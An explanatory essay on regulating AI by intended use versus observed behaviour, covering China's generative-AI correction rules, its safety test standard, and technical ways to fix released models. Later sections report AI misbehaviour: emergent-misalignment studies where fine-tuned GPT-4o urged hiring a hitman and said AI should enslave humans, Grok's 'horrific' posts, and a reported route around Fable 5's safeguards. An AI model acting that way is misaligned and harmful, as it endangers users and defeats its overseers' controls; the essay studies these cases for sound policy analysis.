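# Regulating AI by intended use or by observed behaviour, and the difficulty of requiring harmful outputs to be corrected after release

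## Two ways to attach a legal duty to an AI system

Lawmakers can regulate an artificial intelligence (AI) system by its intended use or by its observed behaviour. A law based on intended use might put requirements on software for ranking job applicants and few or none on software for recommending songs. A law based on behaviour puts requirements on any system that has produced something harmful, whatever its maker intended. One statute can do both. The difference mattered less when most software had a single purpose. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, companies build them into many products, and people keep finding harmful outputs in them after release.

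A company might sell an image tool for editing photographs. Most customers use it to brighten a picture or remove a stranger from the background, but some upload a photograph of a classmate and ask the tool to remove the clothes. The company never advertised that use and its terms forbid it, but the tool produces the image at least sometimes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts non-consensual intimate imagery among the well-documented misuses of AI, but adds that there is still only limited systematic data on how common and how severe such harms are.

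A purpose-based legal duty applies to a system because of what the system is for. A regulator enforcing one would start with the company's instructions and advertisements, see that the tool is meant for photo editing, and ask whether it is safe for that use. Few people consider photo editing dangerous, so the requirements would probably be light. The duty would cover the fake nudes only if the law also required the company to consider misuse.

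A behaviour-based duty is a legal duty that applies because of what a system has done, or what someone can show that it does. Here the regulator would start with the images, and the advertising would hardly matter. The hard part is deciding afterwards what the company must change and how to tell whether the change worked. Among behaviour-based duties, a correction duty raises this problem most directly, because it obliges a company to change a released system after someone has found a harmful output.

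### Intended purpose and the products it suited

The intended purpose of a system is the use that its provider states for it in instructions, marketing and documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that a provider should expect from ordinary human behaviour. These definitions follow the EU's AI Act, as listed in the European Commission's *Article 3*. Using a photo editor to make a fake nude image of a classmate is very likely foreseeable misuse by now. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for a commercial image tool, says that without safeguards the tool's added realism could allow more convincing sexual deepfakes of real people.

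The two ideas come from product-safety law, where they are useful. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain ground. A manufacturer that sells the fabric for roads must meet one European standard, and a manufacturer that sells it for dams must meet another, even if the fabric is identical. The load and the consequences of a failure differ between the two uses, and the manufacturer can tell from the stated purpose which to test for.

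Product law also considers how people are likely to use a product, not only what the seller says it is for. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019) has a category for "migrating products", which manufacturers design for professionals but which consumers are likely to use under reasonably foreseeable conditions. EU consumer-safety rules cover those too. Because product law also takes foreseeable misuse into account, a manufacturer cannot escape responsibility by describing its customers as more careful than they are.

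Regulating by intended use works well when a product has one main use and a short list of likely misuses, because the manufacturer knows what to test and can finish testing. Boine and Rolnick point out that the first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, adopted this approach directly and required only that tests suit the system's intended purpose. That limit is sensible for a program that sorts tumour scans into cancerous and benign.

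Regulating by intended use makes much less sense for a model with no particular use. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares such models to a Swiss army knife, and then describes a restaurant that uses such a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. Later the restaurant lets the same model answer customers' questions about allergens. Nobody has altered the model, but a wrong answer can now kill someone. *The European Union's Regulatory Challenge* (Lanamäki, Väyrynen and Vainionpää, 2024), which follows the AI Act's drafting up to June 2023, also observes that some purposes emerge only during use. The provider also writes the documents that fix the purpose, which creates an incentive problem. *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that some providers of general-purpose systems were already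 trying to reduce their exposure by excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable use policies.

When a company builds one of these models into a tool for checking legal citations, the tool still has a specific purpose, and a regulator can test it against that purpose. This is harder to do for the underlying model, and for products such as chatbots and image editors that people use for many different tasks.

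### How a model produces an output

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material in response to a request. Its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Bengio and colleagues describe how training sets these weights. The developer first runs the model through an enormous collection of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The developer then trains the model further, a stage often called fine-tuning, using a smaller set of examples or rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. Developers usually train a model to decline certain requests during this stage. They can only adjust the weights to make outputs such as nude pictures of classmates rarer, and never write a line of code that forbids them.

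The company usually puts its own instructions, such as a paragraph about tone and forbidden subjects, before a user's request, and the model processes the two together. The company can rewrite these instructions without changing the model's weights.

Sampling comes next. A text model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, the software picks one partly at random, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Many image models start from random noise and refine it step by step. Both kinds of model can therefore give different results for the same request. A setting called temperature controls how far a text model's choices stray from the most probable word, and a number called the random seed determines the random choices in a particular run.

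Finally, most companies put filters around the model. These are separate programs that block certain requests or outputs without changing the model's weights. In OpenAI's image tool, one check runs before the request reaches the image model, another examines the text and pictures that go in, and a third examines the finished image before the user sees it. People therefore use a system made of a model and several other components. Bengio and colleagues likewise distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a product that includes models, an interface and content checks.

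### Why harm is usually a rate

An engineer can repair a kettle that shocks its owner by finding and replacing a loose wire, but a harmful AI output seldom has a single faulty part behind it. A photo editor that turns a classmate's picture into a fake nude uses weights that also draw skin, swimwear and shadows in innocent pictures, and it may refuse the same request a minute later. Sometimes the harm does have one cause that an engineer can find and remove, such as a filter that someone switched off or a bad sentence in the company's instructions to the system. Otherwise, it is sensible to describe the problem as a failure rate, which is the share of requests in a defined set that produce the harmful output.

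In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested how much a model's behaviour can vary by giving 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each request was run 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another AI model sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got responses from more than one category. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable word, 5% to 12% of requests changed category between runs, which Larsen attributes to small differences in hardware calculations and to errors by the AI judge. Responses varied most where it is unclear what a model should refuse, and they varied far more for requests for copyrighted text than for requests about self-harm. The figures may not apply to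 the largest commercial models, but they show that one refusal in a test does not prove a model will refuse again.

Scale makes this worse. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that each request has some probability of producing a given behaviour, and that for many requests that look safe, this probability is small but above zero. If it is *p* for every request, the chance of at least one harmful output in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, a safety test with 1,000 requests has about one chance in a thousand of catching the problem. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people make more than 3 billion images a week with the company's image models. At that rate of harm, a tool that had passed its test would produce about 3,000 harmful images a week. The one in a million is only an illustration,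 but Jones and colleagues report that test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day.

A failure rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which requests it counts. OpenAI tested its image tool on requests it had written to provoke forbidden images. In the sexual category, one of its two new models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, produced a harmless image for 10.4% of requests, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and a forbidden image got through for 0.52%. The company warns that such figures do not show how often these requests come up in ordinary use. The rate of forbidden images is presumably far lower across all customer requests, and could be higher for a determined user who keeps rewording a request. A law that sets a maximum failure rate therefore has to specify which group of requests the limit covers.

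### What a correction duty must specify

An order to fix a faulty kettle is clear enough. But when an AI system causes harm in some fraction of its outputs, a duty to correct it is workable only if the law, or a regulator acting under it, settles six points.

1. What triggers the duty. It could be one complaint with a picture attached, a certain number of complaints, a failure rate above a threshold, or a regulator's finding. If one harmful output is enough, nearly every widely used general-purpose model will be under a correction duty all the time. If the threshold is high, the first victims get nothing.
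2. What counts as the same defect. The company might block the exact words that the complainant reported, and the next user will ask for "a very small bikini". The defect could be that one request, all requests to undress that one person, or all sexual images of real people who have not agreed to them. Too narrow a definition makes the correction worthless, and too broad a one means that no company ever finishes.
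3. The deadline, including the event that starts the clock. Coglianese and Crum note that retraining can take months and cost a great deal, whereas a company can usually switch off a feature the same day. The law may need one date for stopping the harm provisionally and a later one for a lasting repair.
4. Whether the law prescribes a method, a result or a management process. The company has to know if it must take a named step, reach a stated failure rate, or run a procedure for finding and repairing faults.
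5. How the company proves compliance. Somebody must choose the test requests, the number of repetitions and the settings, and somebody other than the company may need to run them. Small tests settle little. OpenAI's share of forbidden sexual images was 2.07% for its previous model and 0.52% for the new one, a drop of three quarters, and the company reports that the difference was not statistically significant.
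6. What follows if the fix fails. The company might get a second attempt, pay a fine, compensate the people in the pictures, or have to disable the feature or take the whole system off the market.

The fourth point draws on an older debate about safety rules. The National Academies' chapter on regulating high-hazard industries, *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, distinguishes rules that require a means from rules that require an end. It also distinguishes rules about one component or pathway from rules about the larger problem. Three kinds of rule matter most for a correction duty.

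A rule that prescribes a method specifies the step a company must take. It might require the maker of the photo editor to retrain the model or install a filter on finished images. Compliance is easy to check, since an inspector can see whether the filter is installed. But the regulator has to know in advance which step will work, and Coglianese and Crum doubt that regulators can know this for models that differ so much in design, training and use.

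A rule that prescribes a result lets the company choose how to achieve it. For example, the rule might cap the share of a defined set of requests that may produce a sexual image of a real person. The company can then retrain the model, add a filter or remove the feature, whichever is cheapest. The difficulty becomes measuring the result. Coglianese and Crum argue that such standards suit narrow, well-defined uses, because someone has to specify the problem in advance and find a way to monitor it. They also warn that firms required to publish test results may learn to score well without reducing the real problem.

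A rule that prescribes a process requires the company to manage the risk itself. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) describes such rules as requiring management systems that identify, prioritise and mitigate safety risks. For the photo editor, this could mean a complaints channel, an investigation of each complaint, a written plan, a new test after every change and records that a regulator can read. *Management-Based Regulation* concludes from case studies in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection that the approach can be effective when firms differ widely and their results are hard to monitor. Coglianese and Crum favour process rules because both conditions hold for general-purpose models. The weakness for the classmate is that a company can carry out every step on paper while its tool keeps producing the pictures.

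Lawmakers can combine the three, for example by requiring a process from everyone and letting a regulator demand a result when the process has failed. But they must specify which they are requiring, because that determines what counts as proof of compliance. If a rule names only a method, a company that has taken the prescribed step has complied, even if the failure rate has not changed.

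## China's draft rule: retrain within three months

On 11 April 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on generative AI and opened them for comment until 10 May. Under Article 15, a provider that discovered a prohibited output, or learned of one from a user, had to filter it and, within three months, keep the model from producing it again. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translate the second requirement as "repeat generation is to be prevented through such methods as optimization training". Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, point out that "optimization" is an odd word here. It presumably means fine-tuning.

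The duty in Article 15 depended only on a service's behaviour. Providers also had to state which users and uses their service was for, but that statement did not affect the duty. The same rule would have applied to a photo editor and a chatbot, provided that the public in mainland China could use them.

### What the draft settled and what it left open

A single output that violated Article 4 was enough to trigger the duty. The article prohibited content involving subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, and required everything a model generated to be "true and accurate". Chatbots routinely get facts wrong, so the duty would have applied to them almost constantly.

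The draft did not define "repeat generation". For the fake nude of a classmate, it could have meant anything from generating that one picture again to generating any such picture of a real person. The provider would prefer the narrowest reading, but the regulator could have insisted on the broadest.

Article 15 did not specify when the three months began, but they presumably ran from the discovery or the report. Article 13 required a provider to stop generating an output once it learned that the output infringed someone's likeness, reputation or privacy, or otherwise broke the measures. The provider would therefore have stopped the harm first and used the three months for a lasting repair. In *China's New AI Regulations*, Zhang (2023) interprets the three months as a grace period. On this reading, the authorities knew that models are hard to control, and the clause might spare them from shutting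 down too many products.

Article 15 required providers to prevent the output from recurring at all, and mentioned further training only as an example of how to do this. A provider that cut its failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a million would have prevented nearly all of the harm but still broken the rule the next time the output appeared.

The draft did not require anyone to test a model after retraining. It required a security assessment only before launch, though it also let regulators demand information about training data and algorithms. In practice, regulators would probably have learned that a repair had failed from the next complaint, since Article 18 gave users the right to report bad outputs to the authorities.

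The draft was much clearer about penalties. If no other law set a penalty, officials could issue a warning or order the provider to correct the problem within a set period. If the provider refused, or the case was serious, they could suspend or terminate the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,500 to $15,000. The fine would be trivial for a large company, so suspension was the heavier penalty.

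### Who objected, and why

Duan, Cai and Zou (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, made the most direct objection to Article 15. In *Highlights of the Draft Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that providers would struggle to trace a bad output to its origin and retrain the model to prevent it from recurring. They also questioned whether a provider should be responsible for every output when users can find ways to produce illegal content anyway. The international law firm Mayer Brown (2023) warned that providers might find the draft's content rules infeasible because models recognise patterns in data without understanding their meaning. In DigiChina's collection of expert reactions, *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, two lawyers at Covington & Burling listed the three-month rule among the draft's practical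 challenges.

A provider can always prevent repetition by switching off the feature, and the phrase "such methods as" seems to leave room for that. With a photo editor, this might mean that customers can no longer edit pictures of people. With a chatbot that has stated something false, the provider would have to switch off the whole chatbot. The technical objection is therefore about how much a provider must switch off to prevent repetition, and it counts more against zero tolerance than against a duty to correct.

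Other critics doubted that the draft put the duty on the right company. Article 5 made firms that offer a model through a programming interface responsible for whatever it generated. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, wrote in the DigiChina collection that this would make the original developer liable even for problems caused by a client company's app design. Sun and Zeng raised the reverse case, a small business that builds a service on an open-weight model. Different contributors have often successively modified such models, and their makers often do not fully disclose the training data. The business would count as the provider, yet it might find retraining difficult or impossible.

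Paul Triolo, another contributor to the collection, thought it was also unclear whether the regulator's officials, who were used to policing online content, could monitor and evaluate AI algorithms.

### What changed in the final measures

Chinese regulators often revise drafts like this one. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan writes that they usually circulate a revised text to the relevant ministries again after public comment, and that some ministries may co-sign the final version. Six other agencies co-signed the final version of this rule, which was issued on 10 July 2023 and took effect on 15 August.

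Article 14 of the final text replaced Article 15 of the draft. Providers must "employ measures such as model optimization training to make corrections", according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The table compares the provisions on correction.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
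| Trigger | Any output that breaks the measures, if the provider finds it or a user reports it | "Illegal content" that the provider discovers |
| First step | Filter the content and stop generating it | Promptly stop generating and transmitting it, and remove it |
| Lasting step | Prevent repetition, through further training or similar means | Make corrections, through further training or similar means |
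| Deadline for the lasting step | Three months | None |
| Report to the authorities | Not required | Required |
| Complaints | From users | From the public, under a published procedure with time limits for replies |
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Penalty where other laws set none | Warning or order to correct, then suspension or termination and a fine | Warning or order to correct, then suspension |

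The change of verb probably matters more than the missing deadline. Under the draft, one repetition after three months would have proved a breach. Under the final text, a provider whose model repeats the output can answer that it did make a correction, and Article 14 sets no standard for how good the correction has to be. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe a wider shift from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct. They go too far, though, when they write that Article 14 merely requires providers to stop, remove and report illegal content, because it still requires them to correct the model.

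Under Article 21, officials can still set a deadline in an individual case by ordering a provider to make corrections within a set period. An official who knows something about the fault can choose a suitable date. This is arguably better than a three-month deadline for every fault, since some repairs take far longer than others.

The draft provided only for complaints from users, and the classmate in the fake picture may never have used the photo editor. The final measures require providers to accept complaints from the public and to report back on the outcome, so she can complain even if she isn't a user.

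Industry seems to have influenced the revision considerably. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), call the three-month limit widely disputed and attribute the general loosening of the rules to industry feedback. Sun and Zeng name Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime among the companies whose comments appear to have shaped the text.

### A pass mark instead of "never again"

The final measures did not specify how to judge whether a model was safe enough. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, now provides a test. It grew out of a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 and a draft standard from May of that year. The current version is dated 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. GB/T means the standard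 is recommended rather than mandatory, but the standard's introduction says that it supports the filing process that public AI services must pass.

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. Eight fall under "socialist core values" and range from subversion to obscenity. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including unauthorised use of a person's likeness. The last two, seriously inaccurate content and content too unreliable to help the user, concern services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information and psychological counselling. The 2023 draft had required every service to produce truthful content, while the standard lists inaccuracy as a risk mainly for services whose intended use makes it dangerous.

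A provider must build three banks of test questions and update them at least once a month. Testers then draw random samples from them.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 checked by software | At least 90% of outputs free of all 31 risks, in both checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
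| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a provider from passing the others with a model that refuses everything. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religious beliefs, which a cautious developer might otherwise block entirely.

A service can meet the 90% mark for harmful content even if it produces prohibited content in response to 100 of the 1,000 questions in the minimum test sample. These questions deliberately probe the listed risks, so the failure rate across ordinary requests should be much lower. The mark applies to the model's output before any other processing. Filters may catch many of the failures before a user sees them, but adding a filter in response to a complaint will not improve the provider's score.

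The 90% is an average over all the risks, so it is a poor guide to any one of them. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on the risk type that covers violence and obscenity, and only 20 on unauthorised likenesses. A photo editor could fail all 70, pass everything else, and score about 96.5%. It might also pass the refusal test. That bank of 500 needs only 20 questions on violence and obscenity, so a tool that complied with all 20 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96%. The fake nudes would still be illegal under the 2023 measures, and a competent inspector would notice them in the results. But a provider could pass without having corrected the fault that someone complained about.

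Under the standard's separate provisions on correction, a provider that finds a safety problem while monitoring a running service must deal with it promptly and improve the model through targeted fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training with rewards and penalties) or other methods. After an important update, it must repeat the safety assessment in-house. An assessor checks compliance by reading the provider's records to see whether it has a monitoring system, logged how it handled problems, and carried out an assessment after each important update. The standard does not require the provider to rerun the reported request or add it to its question bank.

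China ended up with one rule that sets results for the model as a whole and another that sets a process for handling individual faults. This is more realistic than a promise that an output will never recur, because providers can measure a failure rate and keep records. But the provider still decides what counts as the same defect and checks its own repair. CSET also doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

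### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Little is public about how regulators enforce the duty to correct a model, but much more is public about filing, which is mandatory for services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported that 446 generative AI services completed national filing in 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) put the total at 796 by the end of February 2026, with another 481 applications registered through a simpler process for products that call a model already on file. The authorities therefore have a working list of services and a contact at each, but these figures don't show what happens after a service produces something illegal.

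The closest public case to the correction duty comes from Rongchang, a district of Chongqing. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) describes an AI platform whose chat function had generated prohibited material. Regulators cited the Cybersecurity Law and the 2023 measures, warned the operator and ordered it to fix the problems by a specific deadline. These included missing security and content moderation systems, so the operator could perhaps have complied by installing them without changing the model. Officials in Guangdong went further with an app that had generated indecent audio and text. They inspected the company, found its review mechanism inadequate, removed the service and issued a warning, MLex (2025) reported in July.

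OECD's *AI Chat App Developers Convicted for Generating Obscene Content in China* (2026) summarises a Shanghai prosecution of the developers of Alien Chat, a companion app. The court found that they had deliberately altered the model's instructions to make it produce obscene content, which they sold. It imposed prison sentences and fines. It did not need to estimate a failure rate, because the developers had intended the output.

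The regulator's annual campaigns are far larger, and it mostly reports how much they removed. In the first phase of the 2025 campaign, officials dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items of content and shut down about 3,700 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The regulator announced another campaign on 30 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application over data security* (2026) lists Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek among the companies involved in the first results, published that July. By September the campaign had removed or penalised over 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, according to the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026). Deleting a post does not change the model that produced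 it, and none of these totals include how many models providers retrained or how often those models failed afterwards.

Regulators have been more specific about labels. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reported that in April 2026 they penalised three ByteDance products, the video editor CapCut, the character app Maoxiang and the image generator Dreamina, for failing to mark AI-generated content properly. They cited the 2023 measures among other rules. Missing labels are easier to police than harmful outputs because an inspector can open the app and see whether the label is there.

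## What a developer can change in a released model

China's rules name further training as the way to correct a model, but a developer has several other options, most of them faster. The table lists them roughly in order of speed. The times are typical for a model run on a company's own servers and exclude the search for the cause, which can take much longer than the repair.

| Fix | Rough time | What changes | What can undo it |
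|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a feature | Minutes to hours | The product | The same behaviour turning up in another feature |
| Rewriting the company's instructions | Hours | The text the model receives with each request | Long conversations, conflicting requests |
| Adding a filter | Days to weeks | A separate program around the model | New wordings that the filter misses |
| Rollback | Hours to days, if a good earlier version exists | All the weights, back to an older set | The next release |
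| Fine-tuning | Days to weeks | Many weights, slightly | Later training |
| Editing or "unlearning" | Minutes for one fact, weeks for a subject | Weights linked to that fact or subject | Later edits and later training |
| Retraining from scratch | Months | All the weights | Nothing, but the new model may have new faults |

### Removing a feature or rewriting the instructions

The quickest fix is to switch off the part of the product that causes the harm. In July 2025 an update to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, accidentally restored old instructions, and the bot began writing posts that its team later called "horrific". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. The team then deleted the old instructions, so it did not need to retrain the model.

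Switching off a feature takes it away from everyone, including people who used it harmlessly. It also fails when the behaviour has spread beyond the feature. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which it had trained with a reward that happened to favour creature words. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Although OpenAI had rewarded the habit only in that personality, training spread it to the model's ordinary answers. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became rarer. But the next model, GPT-5.5, never offered the personality and still mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had without it.

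OpenAI then added an instruction not to mention goblins to Codex, its coding tool. A company can write such an instruction in an afternoon. It applies to every conversation in that product, but not when a business calls the same model through a programming interface and writes its own instructions.

An instruction makes the unwanted output less likely but does not rule it out. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on such instructions, cites several papers in which clear priorities among instructions kept a model's behaviour consistent, and others in which models broke explicit prohibitions, drifted over long conversations or became less stable as the number of guidelines grew. A company that adds an instruction after every complaint may therefore weaken the earlier instructions.

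*StateWise* (2026) measured how well a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, followed constraints as each of 240 conversations went on. The model met 88.7% of the constraints in force at its first reply and 65.3% at its eighth. Asking it to write down the current constraints before each answer worsened its performance. Larger models probably keep following instructions better, but a test of single requests would miss this kind of failure in any model.

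Written instructions make a company less likely to lose good behaviour when it replaces the model. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 with prompts that either stated a requirement or left it out. When the prompt left the requirement out, an update made compliance worse by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. For example, one minor update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it.

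### Adding a filter

A filter can be as crude as a list of names that a chatbot must not write. OpenAI has used this method to handle some false statements about real people. Most modern filters are small AI models, which block some harmless outputs and miss some harmful ones.

Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest.

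| | Harmful requests | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received per day | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Blocked | 990 | About 100,000 |
| Let through | 10 | About 99.9 million |

The filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and only 0.1% of legitimate ones, yet only about 1% of the requests it blocks are harmful, because legitimate requests are so much more common. If the company made the filter more lenient, so that it blocked 95% of harmful requests and 0.01% of legitimate ones, it would refuse about 10,000 legitimate requests a day and miss 50 harmful ones instead of 10.

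Which setting is better depends on the harm. A hundred thousand refusals a day may be justified to stop sexual images of real children but excessive to stop song lyrics. A correction duty that counts only harmful outputs gives the company no reason to reduce refusals. China's standard does require testing for them, but its limit of 5% on a set of test questions is far looser than the 0.1% in this example.

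Real filters now wrongly refuse fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two generations of filters for Claude, the company's family of models, aimed mainly at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless requests and required 23.7% more computation. The second refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use and required about 1% more computation. It uses less because a simple check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more thorough check. At the scale of the example, the first filter would add about 380,000 wrongful refusals a day, and the second would make about 50,000.

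A company can add a broad filter quickly, but a precise one takes longer. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all questions about biology, because it had not yet worked out how to separate dangerous questions from harmless ones. Over several weeks it rewrote the filter's rules, consulted experts and retrained the filter on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut blocked biology requests by about 85%. Users whose requests were blocked had still received an answer from a weaker model, so a wrongful block inconvenienced them less than a refusal would have.

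The same model shows how fast a company can respond to a specific complaint. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 on 12 June, after Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, says that a new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The suspension lasted under three weeks, including time spent in discussions with the government.

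A filter doesn't change the model, so the company has to keep the filter running on every product that needs it for as long as the model is in use. Anthropic still runs such filters on every request to Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and acknowledges that they block more harmless requests than it would like. A filter is unsatisfying if correction means fixing the model itself, but for the classmate in the fake picture, a filter that reliably blocks the image is as good as a model that can't draw it.

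### Rolling back to an earlier version

A rollback replaces a model with an earlier version the company has kept, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. It needs no new training, and the company already knows how the old version behaves. A rollback works well when a recent update introduced the fault. It would have been little use against the goblins, because OpenAI first noticed them after GPT-5.1 and understood them only several models later.

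Rolling back a model also takes away whatever the newer version did better. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a search result answers a query. Upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while going back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. These figures come from one task and one way of asking the question, but they suggest that a rollback can break more than the update did. It may also undo earlier safety fixes.

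A rollback is a temporary fix, because the company will eventually want to release a new version, and someone will have to make sure the fault doesn't return with it.

### Fine-tuning, and what else it changes

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the correction reaches every product that uses the new version, including those whose makers write their own instructions. The training may take only hours, but preparing the examples and testing the result can take weeks.

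The main worry is that training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman, and it said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

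In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picked up the bad intent implied by the examples, not just the flaws. The 20% rate is for eight questions chosen because they showed the effect. The rate was 6% on a broader set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

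A company repairing a fault would train on good answers, so these experiments don't predict the effect of an ordinary correction, but they are more relevant to a careless one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was subtly wrong, but code required three quarters. A developer using machine-written training examples to meet a deadline could plausibly get a quarter of them wrong in a specialised field. The goblins are a milder case of the same problem in a real product.

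The OpenAI study also contains some of the best evidence that targeted fixes work. The researchers started with a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After 35 training steps, or about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, even though the misalignment came from training on code.

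On a wider set of tests, every type of misbehaviour became less common, but some types did not return to their original level within 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice lost most of its hostility but remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining a model on correct examples of the task it got wrong therefore seems safer. Wang and colleagues caution that their result applies to this type of misalignment and doesn't show that light fine-tuning can fix every bad behaviour.

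Developers may also be able to prevent such side effects during the repair. The persona study found a pattern of internal activity, present in the model before any fine-tuning, that seemed to cause the broad misalignment. Suppressing the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, which is good evidence that the pattern causes the behaviour. To use this method, a developer has to know which pattern to suppress.

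Other results are less encouraging. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause the effect, and scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in different ways. As with China's 90% mark, the overall score can improve while the reported fault remains. They also cite earlier work in which repaired models passed standard tests but still misbehaved in certain contexts.

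Later training may also undo a successful repair. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which modifying a fairly safe model, sometimes for harmless reasons, brought out harmful behaviour. Many companies let business customers fine-tune a hosted model for their own work, and a customer who does this could unintentionally undo a correction.

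### Editing a fact or "unlearning" a subject

Suppose a chatbot keeps falsely stating that an innocent man went to prison. Fine-tuning seems poorly suited to correcting one false statement, and researchers have developed ways to edit single facts. One family of methods finds the layers of the network that matter most for recalling the fact and changes the weights there. An edit takes far less computation than retraining, and early tests suggested that it nearly always worked.

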